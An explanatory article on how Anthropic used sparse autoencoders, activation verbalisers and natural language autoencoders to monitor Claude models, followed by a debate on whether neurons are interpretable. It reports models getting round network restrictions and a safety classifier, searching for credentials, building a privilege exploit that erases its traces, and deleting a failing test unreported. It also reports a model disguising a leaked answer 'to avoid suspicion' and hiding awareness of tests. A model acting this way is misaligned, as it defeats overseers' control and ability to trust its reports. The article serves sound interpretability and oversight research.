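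In the third episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task left it without the tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it considered this workaround, a latent for guilt and shame over wrongdoing fired. Emptying the files was a valid solution, and a reader of the transcript might have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for something it represents as wrong could encourage it to ignore restrictions elsewhere, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

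In a separate review that used only text, Claude Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated how surprising or concerning each summary was. This review found the most notable problem, which was that the model occasionally got round network restrictions to download data that made its task easier. It tried to in about 0.05 per cent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent. The text review also found the model reaching a command line from a restricted graphical interface, much as it had in the browser episode. So finding that kind of behaviour didn't require an SAE. The emptied files are a better argument for using one, but Anthropic doesn't compare the two methods on the same transcripts.

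### Rule-breaking in coding sessions

The researchers also applied the SAE to sessions they already knew had gone wrong. In one, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, asked the model to submit a change that needed credentials it didn't have. After the user insisted that the model had managed this before, it searched the computer for credentials. During the search, latents fired for security risks, unsafe code, persisting after failure and trying a fallback. Anthropic concluded that the model represented the search as risky, but found no clear evidence that it represented the search as wrong.

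Steering the unsafe-code latent in either direction reduced the search for credentials. Turning it down made the model do the task by ordinary means, while turning it up made the model stop and refuse more often. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common and a larger one made the model refuse. Anthropic's explanation is that the latent represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. If so, a strong activation may precede either misbehaviour or a refusal, and a monitor that reads only the latent can't distinguish the two.

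In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned a way round it. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although its text mentioned none of these. The activation verbaliser's account was more innocent, describing the model as considering its workaround legitimate. Anthropic reconciles the two by treating the latents as evidence that the model was getting round a check, but not of whether it thought that was wrong. This reading is sensible and should apply to other episodes in which a latent with an alarming description fires.

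To look for causes of destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the researchers tested some SAE latents along with emotion and persona vectors. They report reliable effects only from the vectors. Steering towards calm emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration or a cautious persona made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions.

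### Two cover-ups

Anthropic monitored internal use and found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, none of them by the final version of the model. The researchers examined two cases from earlier versions in detail.

In the first case, the model needed to edit files that it didn't have permission to change. After a long search, it found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and called the approach "sneaky". Latents for backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active as it wrote the plan. The model also designed the exploit to disable itself after running. It wrote in a code comment that this would keep later comparisons of the files tidy, which Anthropic accepts is technically plausible. But a latent for strategic manipulation was active during the clean-up, and one for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote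 the line that activated the exploit. The verbaliser described the clean-up as a way to avoid detection.

Here the internal evidence adds something, because the comment gave an innocent reason while the latents suggested concealment. It isn't conclusive, since code that gains extra privileges and then removes its traces resembles malware regardless of who wrote it or why. A latent associated with concealment through examples of malware might therefore fire on the code itself. One control would be to have the model write similar code in an authorised security exercise, where it has nothing to hide, and see whether the same latents fire. Anthropic doesn't report such a control.

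In the second case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model didn't disclose this. It submitted the leaked number and widened the confidence interval around it to avoid suspicion, writing in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

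The latents give a timeline of this episode:

- **The broad search:** none of the concerning latents was active.
- **The answer appears:** latents for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly, and one for a "point of no return" fired as the model noted that it now had the data.
- **The excuse:** latents for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" fired as the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional.
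- **The interval:** latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation fired as the model chose its width.

Anthropic takes the absence of active cheating latents at the first step as a sign that the search was accidental. Such an absence is usually weak evidence, but it is somewhat stronger here because the dictionary evidently had latents for cheating, and they fired later in the same session. They might still have failed to fire on a deliberate search that looked like ordinary debugging.

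The third step is harder to interpret. Anthropic suggests that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat dishonest excuse. But if the search was an accident, that part of the explanation was true, so these latents may respond to the language of excuses whether or not an excuse is honest. Detecting the cover-up didn't require an SAE, because the model had written down why it was widening the interval.

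Anthropic concludes from these episodes and others that the early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where the text left this unclear. The written reasoning already supports that conclusion for the leaked answer, but the conclusion about the permissions workaround depends more on the descriptions of a few latents and on a verbaliser whose output is sometimes fabricated.

### Awareness of being tested

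A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Counting how often the model mentions being tested isn't enough to detect this. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic found that it could often distinguish them from real use without saying so. The blogger thezvi predicted in *Claude Opus 4.6* that later models would make this distinction better and mention it less.

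For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the activation verbaliser to measure unspoken awareness of being evaluated. Another model put Mythos Preview through simulated scenarios, and the researchers removed those that openly mentioned evaluation. They then had the verbaliser describe the activation just before each reply. Mythos Preview showed no sign of awareness, spoken or unspoken, on 83.0 per cent of turns, and 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. The remaining 7.6 per cent showed awareness, mostly without the model mentioning it.

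Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic gives a figure of about 29 per cent, mainly because it counts whole conversations there instead of turns. If each turn had an independent 7.6 per cent chance of showing awareness, 27 per cent of four-turn conversations would show it at least once. As a control, the researchers applied the verbaliser to about 2,700 turns from real Claude Code sessions and found signs of awareness in only seven. This suggests that the verbaliser doesn't flag awareness indiscriminately, although those sessions were also less dramatic than the simulated ones. A contrastive vector for the same concept was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so the percentages depend a good deal on the tool used.

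To learn whether awareness of tests affected behaviour, the researchers subtracted contrastive vectors, not SAE latents, from the activations of an earlier version of the model. They used one vector for recognising a test, one for sensitivity to monitoring and one for behaving differently when observed. As a control, they steered with vectors made from harmless sentence pairs, such as a train arriving or leaving. Suppressing awareness of tests moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with this awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

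Developers used SAE latents again when examining two training episodes in which the model seemed to be reasoning silently about its grader. In the first, the instructions ruled out macros, but the model used them anyway and added an unused variable declaring that it hadn't. The verbaliser's output described the variable as a trick to mislead a checker. In the second, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The verbaliser's output referred to grading on roughly a tenth of the transcript's tokens.

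On the second transcript, a latent for knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion, but the researchers found no latent for awareness of a grader. They trusted the verbaliser because it had mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the concept. If so, the SAE clearly missed a concept that the model was using, and the researchers noticed only because they had a second tool. The other possibility is that the verbaliser repeatedly described reasoning that wasn't there, although its account is more plausible because the instructions mentioned a reward for passing the tests. The researchers didn't test whether awareness of the grader affected the model's behaviour in either transcript.

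### Before and after Mythos Preview

Anthropic had also examined the internals of earlier models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the model's internal representations during training and describes experiments that inhibited its awareness of being evaluated. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed SAE latents among the interpretability methods it had "experimented with" as practical tools. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic monitored training transcripts at such a scale.

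Anthropic used the same SAE procedure again for Claude Opus 4.7, which suggests it had become routine. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, still has a separate section on large-scale monitoring of activations. Anthropic changed the tool for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, and used the new one again for Claude Opus 5 in July. It gave an investigating copy of Claude a natural language autoencoder, which builds on the activation verbaliser. For Opus 5, the investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged and looked for mismatches between the model's internal states and its visible reasoning. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 does not mention SAEs in its section on model internals.

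The newer tool revealed familiar concerns, such as reasoning about a grader and awareness that an action was destructive. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that steering against grader awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. Anthropic had thus begun to test the causal question left open with Mythos Preview. SAE latents played a leading part in the monitoring it published in April but no visible part in what it published in July, though its researchers may still use SAEs for work that the cards don't describe.

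OpenAI has also used an SAE to study personas in GPT-4o, a commercial model, while Google DeepMind's published tests were on Gemma. This work was research, and it doesn't show how either company checks its largest models before release.

### Did any decision depend on the SAE?

The clearest effect was on training. Anthropic writes that it sometimes fixed problems in training that it had found through SAE monitoring. It doesn't list the fixes or say whether the text review had also found these problems. It never used the latents directly as a training signal. This was a sensible precaution, because penalising a latent could teach the model to misbehave without activating it.

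When the researchers tried to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour had become more common during post-training, they struggled to trace the change to particular latents. The effect of steering with a latent often changed as training went on, and had no clear relation to how much more active the latent had become. In some cases they used a simpler method and traced the behaviour to the training data by searching it for key phrases.

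Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its ability to attack software. Earlier, Anthropic had run a 24-hour review, with about a dozen lines of testing, to decide whether to let its own staff use the model widely. The tests Anthropic lists include an audit in which the model's awareness of being evaluated was suppressed, but no search with SAE latents. The review found no coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic went ahead. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged later in monitored use. A faster or better SAE analysis might not have helped, because the review included too few of the long coding sessions in which the problems arose.

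In a separate update on the model's alignment risk, Anthropic bases its core findings on the model's behaviour and abilities, improvements in monitoring, and errors in its own processes. Internal evidence played a supporting part in the card. For example, Anthropic argues that the verbaliser's figure for unspoken awareness, 29 per cent of transcripts, is low enough, together with other evidence, for its tests to give a reasonably complete picture.

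A worrying internal result doesn't necessarily delay a release either. According to longform.social's summary, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, suppressing awareness of being evaluated increased deception more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and Anthropic released the model before fully resolving the finding.

### Could anyone outside check?

Outsiders can judge whether Anthropic's reasoning makes sense, but they can't repeat its analysis. For several episodes, the card shows excerpts from the transcript, the texts that most strongly activate the relevant latents, and the tokens those latents promote. Readers can use these to spot a badly chosen description, but they would need the model's activations, the SAE and many more transcripts to learn how often the same latents fire in harmless sessions.

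The two accounts of the leaked answer show why access matters. In the introduction to its alignment assessment, Anthropic writes that the model tried to solve the question independently and made sure its answer wasn't too accurate. In the later analysis, Anthropic writes that the model submitted the leaked number and widened the interval. Both may be partial descriptions of the same session, but readers can't tell without the transcript.

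External testers examined these models mostly through their behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 before release with full access to its written reasoning. In findings that Anthropic republishes, the institute warns that good results may not represent behaviour in real use, because models may recognise a test and act on this without mentioning it. Anthropic's tools are meant to measure this unstated recognition inside the model, but the institute doesn't report using them.

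Another weakness is that developers use Claude to assess Claude. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the evaluators are mostly from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The SAE monitoring of Mythos Preview has the same weakness, because a Claude-based pipeline sorted the flagged transcripts before any person read them.

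## Do newer methods make sparse autoencoders unnecessary?

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic switched from SAE latents to natural language autoencoders in its published audits. In October, a researcher at Goodfire argued that a model's own neurons are clear enough to study directly, without training a second network to untangle them. Each alternative fixes some of the faults of SAEs but leaves others. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already changed how it chooses between methods.

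### Choosing the method by the task

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the approach Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now takes. Researchers pick a goal that matters for the safety of future systems, such as making a model believe it is not being tested. They then look for a proxy task that tracks the goal and can be measured on today's models, and use whatever method does best on it, however simple. They can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, they try another approach or project.

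Nanda's team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve SAEs' scores, and he doesn't think he learned much from it. He learned more once the team used SAEs for practical tasks. SAEs were good for generating explanations that nobody expected, but they did worse than linear probes and steering vectors when the concept was already known.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also influenced Nanda. The model misbehaved suspiciously rarely in tests, and it turned out to be recognising them. Researchers subtracted a vector made by contrasting prompts like "you're in a test" with ones like "you are talking to a real user". This seemed to suppress the recognition, so they could test the model properly again. He points out that attempts to reverse-engineer whole models had contributed nothing to this result.

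The pragmatic strategy doesn't rule out SAEs. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model's developers would need to show whether it was confused or acted deliberately, and an SAE might suggest explanations they hadn't considered. But they would have no reason to prefer an SAE if reading the transcript or editing the prompt answered the question sooner.

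### The case for understanding the whole model

Barez and colleagues contrast this strategy with ambitious interpretability, which aims to explain a model's mechanisms completely. One argument for the ambitious approach is that a proxy task needs an answer researchers can check, so it favours failures they already know how to produce. A method could do well on every such task and still miss a new form of deception.

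Simple methods also give researchers little insight into why they stop working. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that a linear probe for a concept reveals almost nothing about how a model uses the concept, and may detect it only in the contexts covered by the researchers' examples. If developers penalise a model during training for using the probe's direction, the model can learn to store the concept elsewhere. Someone who understood how the model uses the concept would be more likely to notice the change.

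Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most. In essay passages quoted by thezvi, he compares the work to a crossword, where every solved entry limits what its neighbours can be. He also expects deceptive behaviour to depend on smaller mechanisms that researchers wouldn't know to look for until they had mapped that part of the model.

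The crossword comparison works only if researchers can tell when an entry is right. For SAEs they often can't, because an autoencoder with mostly random directions can score nearly as well as an ordinary one on several of the usual tests. Nanda's demand for measurable tasks is a sensible response to this problem, and the ambitious strategy needs its own. But completeness still matters for ruling a problem out, and success on proxy tasks doesn't provide it, no matter how many tasks are used.

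### Describing an activation in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that, like an SAE, compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but uses a written explanation as the compressed form. It requires three copies of a language model. One, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the activation verbaliser, takes an activation and writes an explanation. The third, the activation reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation:

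$$x\;\xrightarrow{\text{verbaliser}}\;\text{explanation}\;\xrightarrow{\text{reconstructor}}\;\hat{x}$$

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so Anthropic can't train the verbaliser on examples of good answers. Instead, it runs a lot of text through the target, collects activations, and trains the other two copies together to make *x̂* as similar as possible to *x*. It uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions. Early in training the explanations are uninformative and the reconstructions are poor, but both improve.

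Natural language autoencoders avoid a weak step in using SAEs, which is describing the latents after training. A bad description has no effect on how well an SAE reconstructs activations. A natural language autoencoder reconstructs them from the text, so the text has to contain the information needed. Text can also express how concepts relate, as in "the user is lying to the assistant", whereas a list of active latents for users, lies and assistants doesn't show who is lying to whom.

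Anthropic used the method on simulated situations in which Claude had a chance to behave badly. In one, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail the engineer. Even when Claude wrote nothing about being tested, some explanations of its activations described the scenario as constructed to manipulate it. In a test for destructive actions during coding, explanations indicated 16 per cent of the time that Claude was aware of being evaluated, although it never mentioned this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26 per cent. In ordinary conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on, it was below 1 per cent.

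The method's explanations also helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes reply to English questions in other languages.

### The audit without training data

Anthropic tested whether the explanations could help an auditor discover a model's hidden motivation. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to pursue this motivation, which gave it dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. To succeed, the auditor had to identify the single motivation behind these habits.

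In earlier versions of this game, interpretability tools had worked by leading auditors to the training data that caused the behaviour, but this time the auditor had no access to that data. It found the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3 per cent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Anthropic had trained both the natural language autoencoders and the SAEs only on general data, so neither gained an advantage from the text that taught the motivation.

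The new method therefore multiplied the success rate by at least four, but an auditor would still have failed about six times in seven. Ten independent attempts, each with a 15 per cent chance of success, would include at least one correct answer about 80 per cent of the time. But the auditor would need some way to recognise the correct answer, and the attempts may not be independent, because the same misleading explanations could appear in all of them. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment, but it is a harder test than one in which the auditor can search the training data. The result is good evidence that this tool finds things that SAEs miss.

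### Invented explanations and their cost

An explanation can be wrong even when the reconstruction is good. In one of Anthropic's examples, the verbaliser attributed phrases such as "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain them. The training score doesn't directly penalise invented phrases. If an activation mostly records that a passage is about clothes, an invented phrase about a jacket may help the reconstructor as much as an accurate one.

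A false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch than a false quotation, because it can't be checked against the transcript. The verbaliser is also a copy of the model it describes, so it might detect a shutdown and blackmail in an activation, then add the suspicion of a test that such a scene would usually prompt. The low rate of apparent test awareness in ordinary conversations shows that it doesn't add this suspicion everywhere. But few of those conversations would have looked as contrived as the tests, so the comparison doesn't rule out this mistake. Anthropic's researchers therefore try to confirm what the explanations suggest with independent methods before fully trusting it.

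SAEs can provide one of those independent checks because they fail in different ways. A latent can have a bad description or fail to fire, but it can't make up a new sentence for each token. If an SAE and a newer method agree, that is stronger evidence than either result alone, although something misleading in the text could have affected both.

The other reason to keep SAEs is that they need much less compute. A natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens to explain each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, explaining every token of a 100,000-token transcript would mean generating 30 million tokens. An SAE's encoder needs only one matrix multiplication per activation and generates no text. Anthropic considers natural language autoencoders impractical for monitoring a model at scale during training, and it used SAE latents for that purpose with Mythos Preview.

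SAE latents are also easier to count than written descriptions. If latent 4,071 fires on 3 per cent of one model's answers and 9 per cent of another's, both figures refer to the same latent. Two paragraphs may describe the same concept in different words, so someone has to group them by concept before comparing how often it appears.

### Stored content and computation

SAEs and natural language autoencoders both describe what an activation contains. Transcoders describe what one part of the network does to it. If the part turns an input *x* into an output *y*, an SAE and a transcoder have different targets:

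$$\text{SAE: }\;x\to f(x)\to\hat{x}\approx x\qquad\qquad\text{transcoder: }\;x\to f(x)\to\hat{y}\approx y$$

Suppose a layer writes "Sacramento" into the activation only when both "capital" and "California" are present. With each present feature counted as 1, it could calculate

$$\text{Sacramento}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{capital}+\text{California}-1)$$

which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. An SAE trained on the layer's input might have latents for "capital" and "California", and one trained on its output might have a latent for "Sacramento". Neither dictionary contains the rule that connects them. A single transcoder latent can contain the whole rule, because its encoder reads the two inputs and its decoder writes the result. An auditor could see from its weights that mentioning California alone would not be enough.

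This makes transcoders better for tracing how a model reached an answer, but they share several of SAEs' problems. They also learn a dictionary and are trained to use few latents, so they can split and absorb concepts. The best one for Claude 3.5 Haiku left more than a fifth of its target unexplained. Transcoders can also learn the wrong rule. If California appeared in the training text only in questions about capitals, a latent that didn't depend on the word "capital" would reproduce the layer's output perfectly on that text but fail on other text.

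Anthropic's July 2026 work on verbalisable representations divides a model's activity differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* reports that Anthropic found similarities between a part of Claude's activity called the J-space and the global workspace, a proposed system in the human mind that makes information widely available for reasoning. According to the essay, Claude loses its ability to reason across several steps without the J-space. If so, the J-space is a sensible place to look for deliberate plans, which usually take several steps. A harmful habit that needs no reasoning may lie outside the J-space, where an SAE could still be useful.

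### Are neurons readable after all?

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In his 15 October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He is unusually well placed to argue this, since he helped write the 2020 work that popularised the idea of superposition and later started OpenAI's project to interpret neurons automatically.

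His main estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. They count the "poles" of neurons. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, each calculated from the input *x*:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor works as a gate that is nearly closed when *g·x* is strongly negative. When the gate is open, the neuron adds its output direction *w* to the residual stream if the second factor is positive and subtracts it if the second factor is negative. The neuron's positive and negative activations can therefore serve different functions.

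Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These are percentages of poles, not neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81 per cent of neurons, and those two jobs might be unrelated.

He thinks most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and expands to related ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, described in thezvi's excerpts, fired on "pr", on web addresses in base64 and on Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and began translating the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

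Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an old image model, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. That description can be tested on other images, and Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

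### The challenge to superposition

If superposition caused these mixtures, they should be worst in small networks, which have the fewest neurons to spare. Cammarata did not find this pattern when he trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while the larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. With newer architectural features but the same model size and training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer, where he had once been able to interpret almost none. He concludes that the earlier neurons were hard to interpret because the architecture learned badly in its deeper layers and the tools were weak.

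Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several dog neurons. He and a colleague had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from that combination, but he now reports that none of them do. This removes a famous piece of evidence for superposition, though it doesn't show that superposition never happens. Clearer neurons would not settle the question either, because, in the words of one post's title, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

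The figures for language models have also risen, but the earlier and later ones don't measure the same thing. OpenAI's 2023 project found 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning. Comparing the 1.7 per cent with the 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B also means comparing different models.

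Cammarata acknowledges much of this. His figure depends on how weak an activation he counts and how broadly he defines a job. One neuron activates most strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines, which could count as one job or several. *NeuronScope* (2026) deliberately divides each neuron's responses into separate groups, such as words about causes and uses of prepositions. A simplified version of its method found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

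### Objections and further tests

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Dean Ball, who is sympathetic to the essay, imagines in Hyperdimensional a neuron that fires for sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin because Italy produces them all. With a loose definition, a clever enough reader can find a common theme in almost any list, so a theme should count as an explanation only if it predicts new cases.

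Nanda's other objection is that even correct descriptions of every neuron wouldn't give an auditor a list of everything the model can represent, because neurons can also represent things in combination. A neuron that responds to pointed objects might be harmless alone but contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with one that responds to socks. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million possible pairs, and many more combinations of three or more.

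Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire published a more technical study in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers traced which earlier neurons caused each neuron to fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one dominant mode. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes.

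Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the main neuron layers raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent, so its performance seems to depend mostly on strong activations. This is encouraging, but it still leaves many activations to interpret. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, 780 would remain, compared with fewer than 300 active latents in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet.

In the study's easiest test of neuron descriptions, a judge model that read a description could tell text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The same comparison makes SAE latents look better than they are. Two harder tests are more convincing. In one, the researchers silenced a neuron and put in values predicted from its description, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could fix. In the other, they used descriptions to write texts that made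 neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Work at Anthropic points to the same conclusion, though it measures something else. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron could pass this test and still serve unrelated functions at different times. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. The neuron is easy to describe from its outputs, but an auditor searching for hacking would have to know that "John" was relevant.

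Older results are less favourable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained the image model AlexNet more completely than its neurons did and were easier for people to understand. AlexNet dates from 2012, so the result is compatible with Cammarata's claim that later architectures learn cleaner neurons.

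### What would remain for SAEs to do?

If Cammarata is right, the case for training SAEs on neuron layers becomes much weaker. The output of such a layer is, apart from any constant term, exactly the sum of what its neurons add:

$$y=\sum_i a_i\,w_i$$

Analyzing a model's neurons directly involves no reconstruction error, no dictionary size to choose, and no random seed that changes the units from one analysis to the next. Neurons may become more specialized in a larger model, but that is a property of the model itself rather than of a separate network trained to describe it. Researchers can also compare the same neuron in a fine-tuned model and its original.

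Neurons may share the other main advantage of SAEs, that they need no labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons based on the texts that activate them, their descriptions and the words they promote. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. In a separate test, they helped show that most of the methods used to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it.

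Most SAEs in safety work, however, are applied to the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons add their outputs to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, and the attention layers add theirs too. Even if every neuron had one clear function, their output directions couldn't all be at right angles to each other, so their contributions would overlap and would still need to be separated.

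Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this difference. She thinks a typical model compresses features in its residual stream, where saving space matters much more, but not in its neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata's finding about neurons and the original reason for training SAEs on the residual stream are both sound.

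A researcher could avoid the SAE by tracing a residual-stream activation back to the neurons that wrote to it, but attention complicates the trace by moving information between tokens. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes another alternative for the residual stream. It represents a concept as a small group of dimensions instead of a single direction, which he says suits curved families of features better. He expects researchers to use a similar method for the residual stream, individual neurons for the neuron layers, and a method that breaks up the model's weights for attention.
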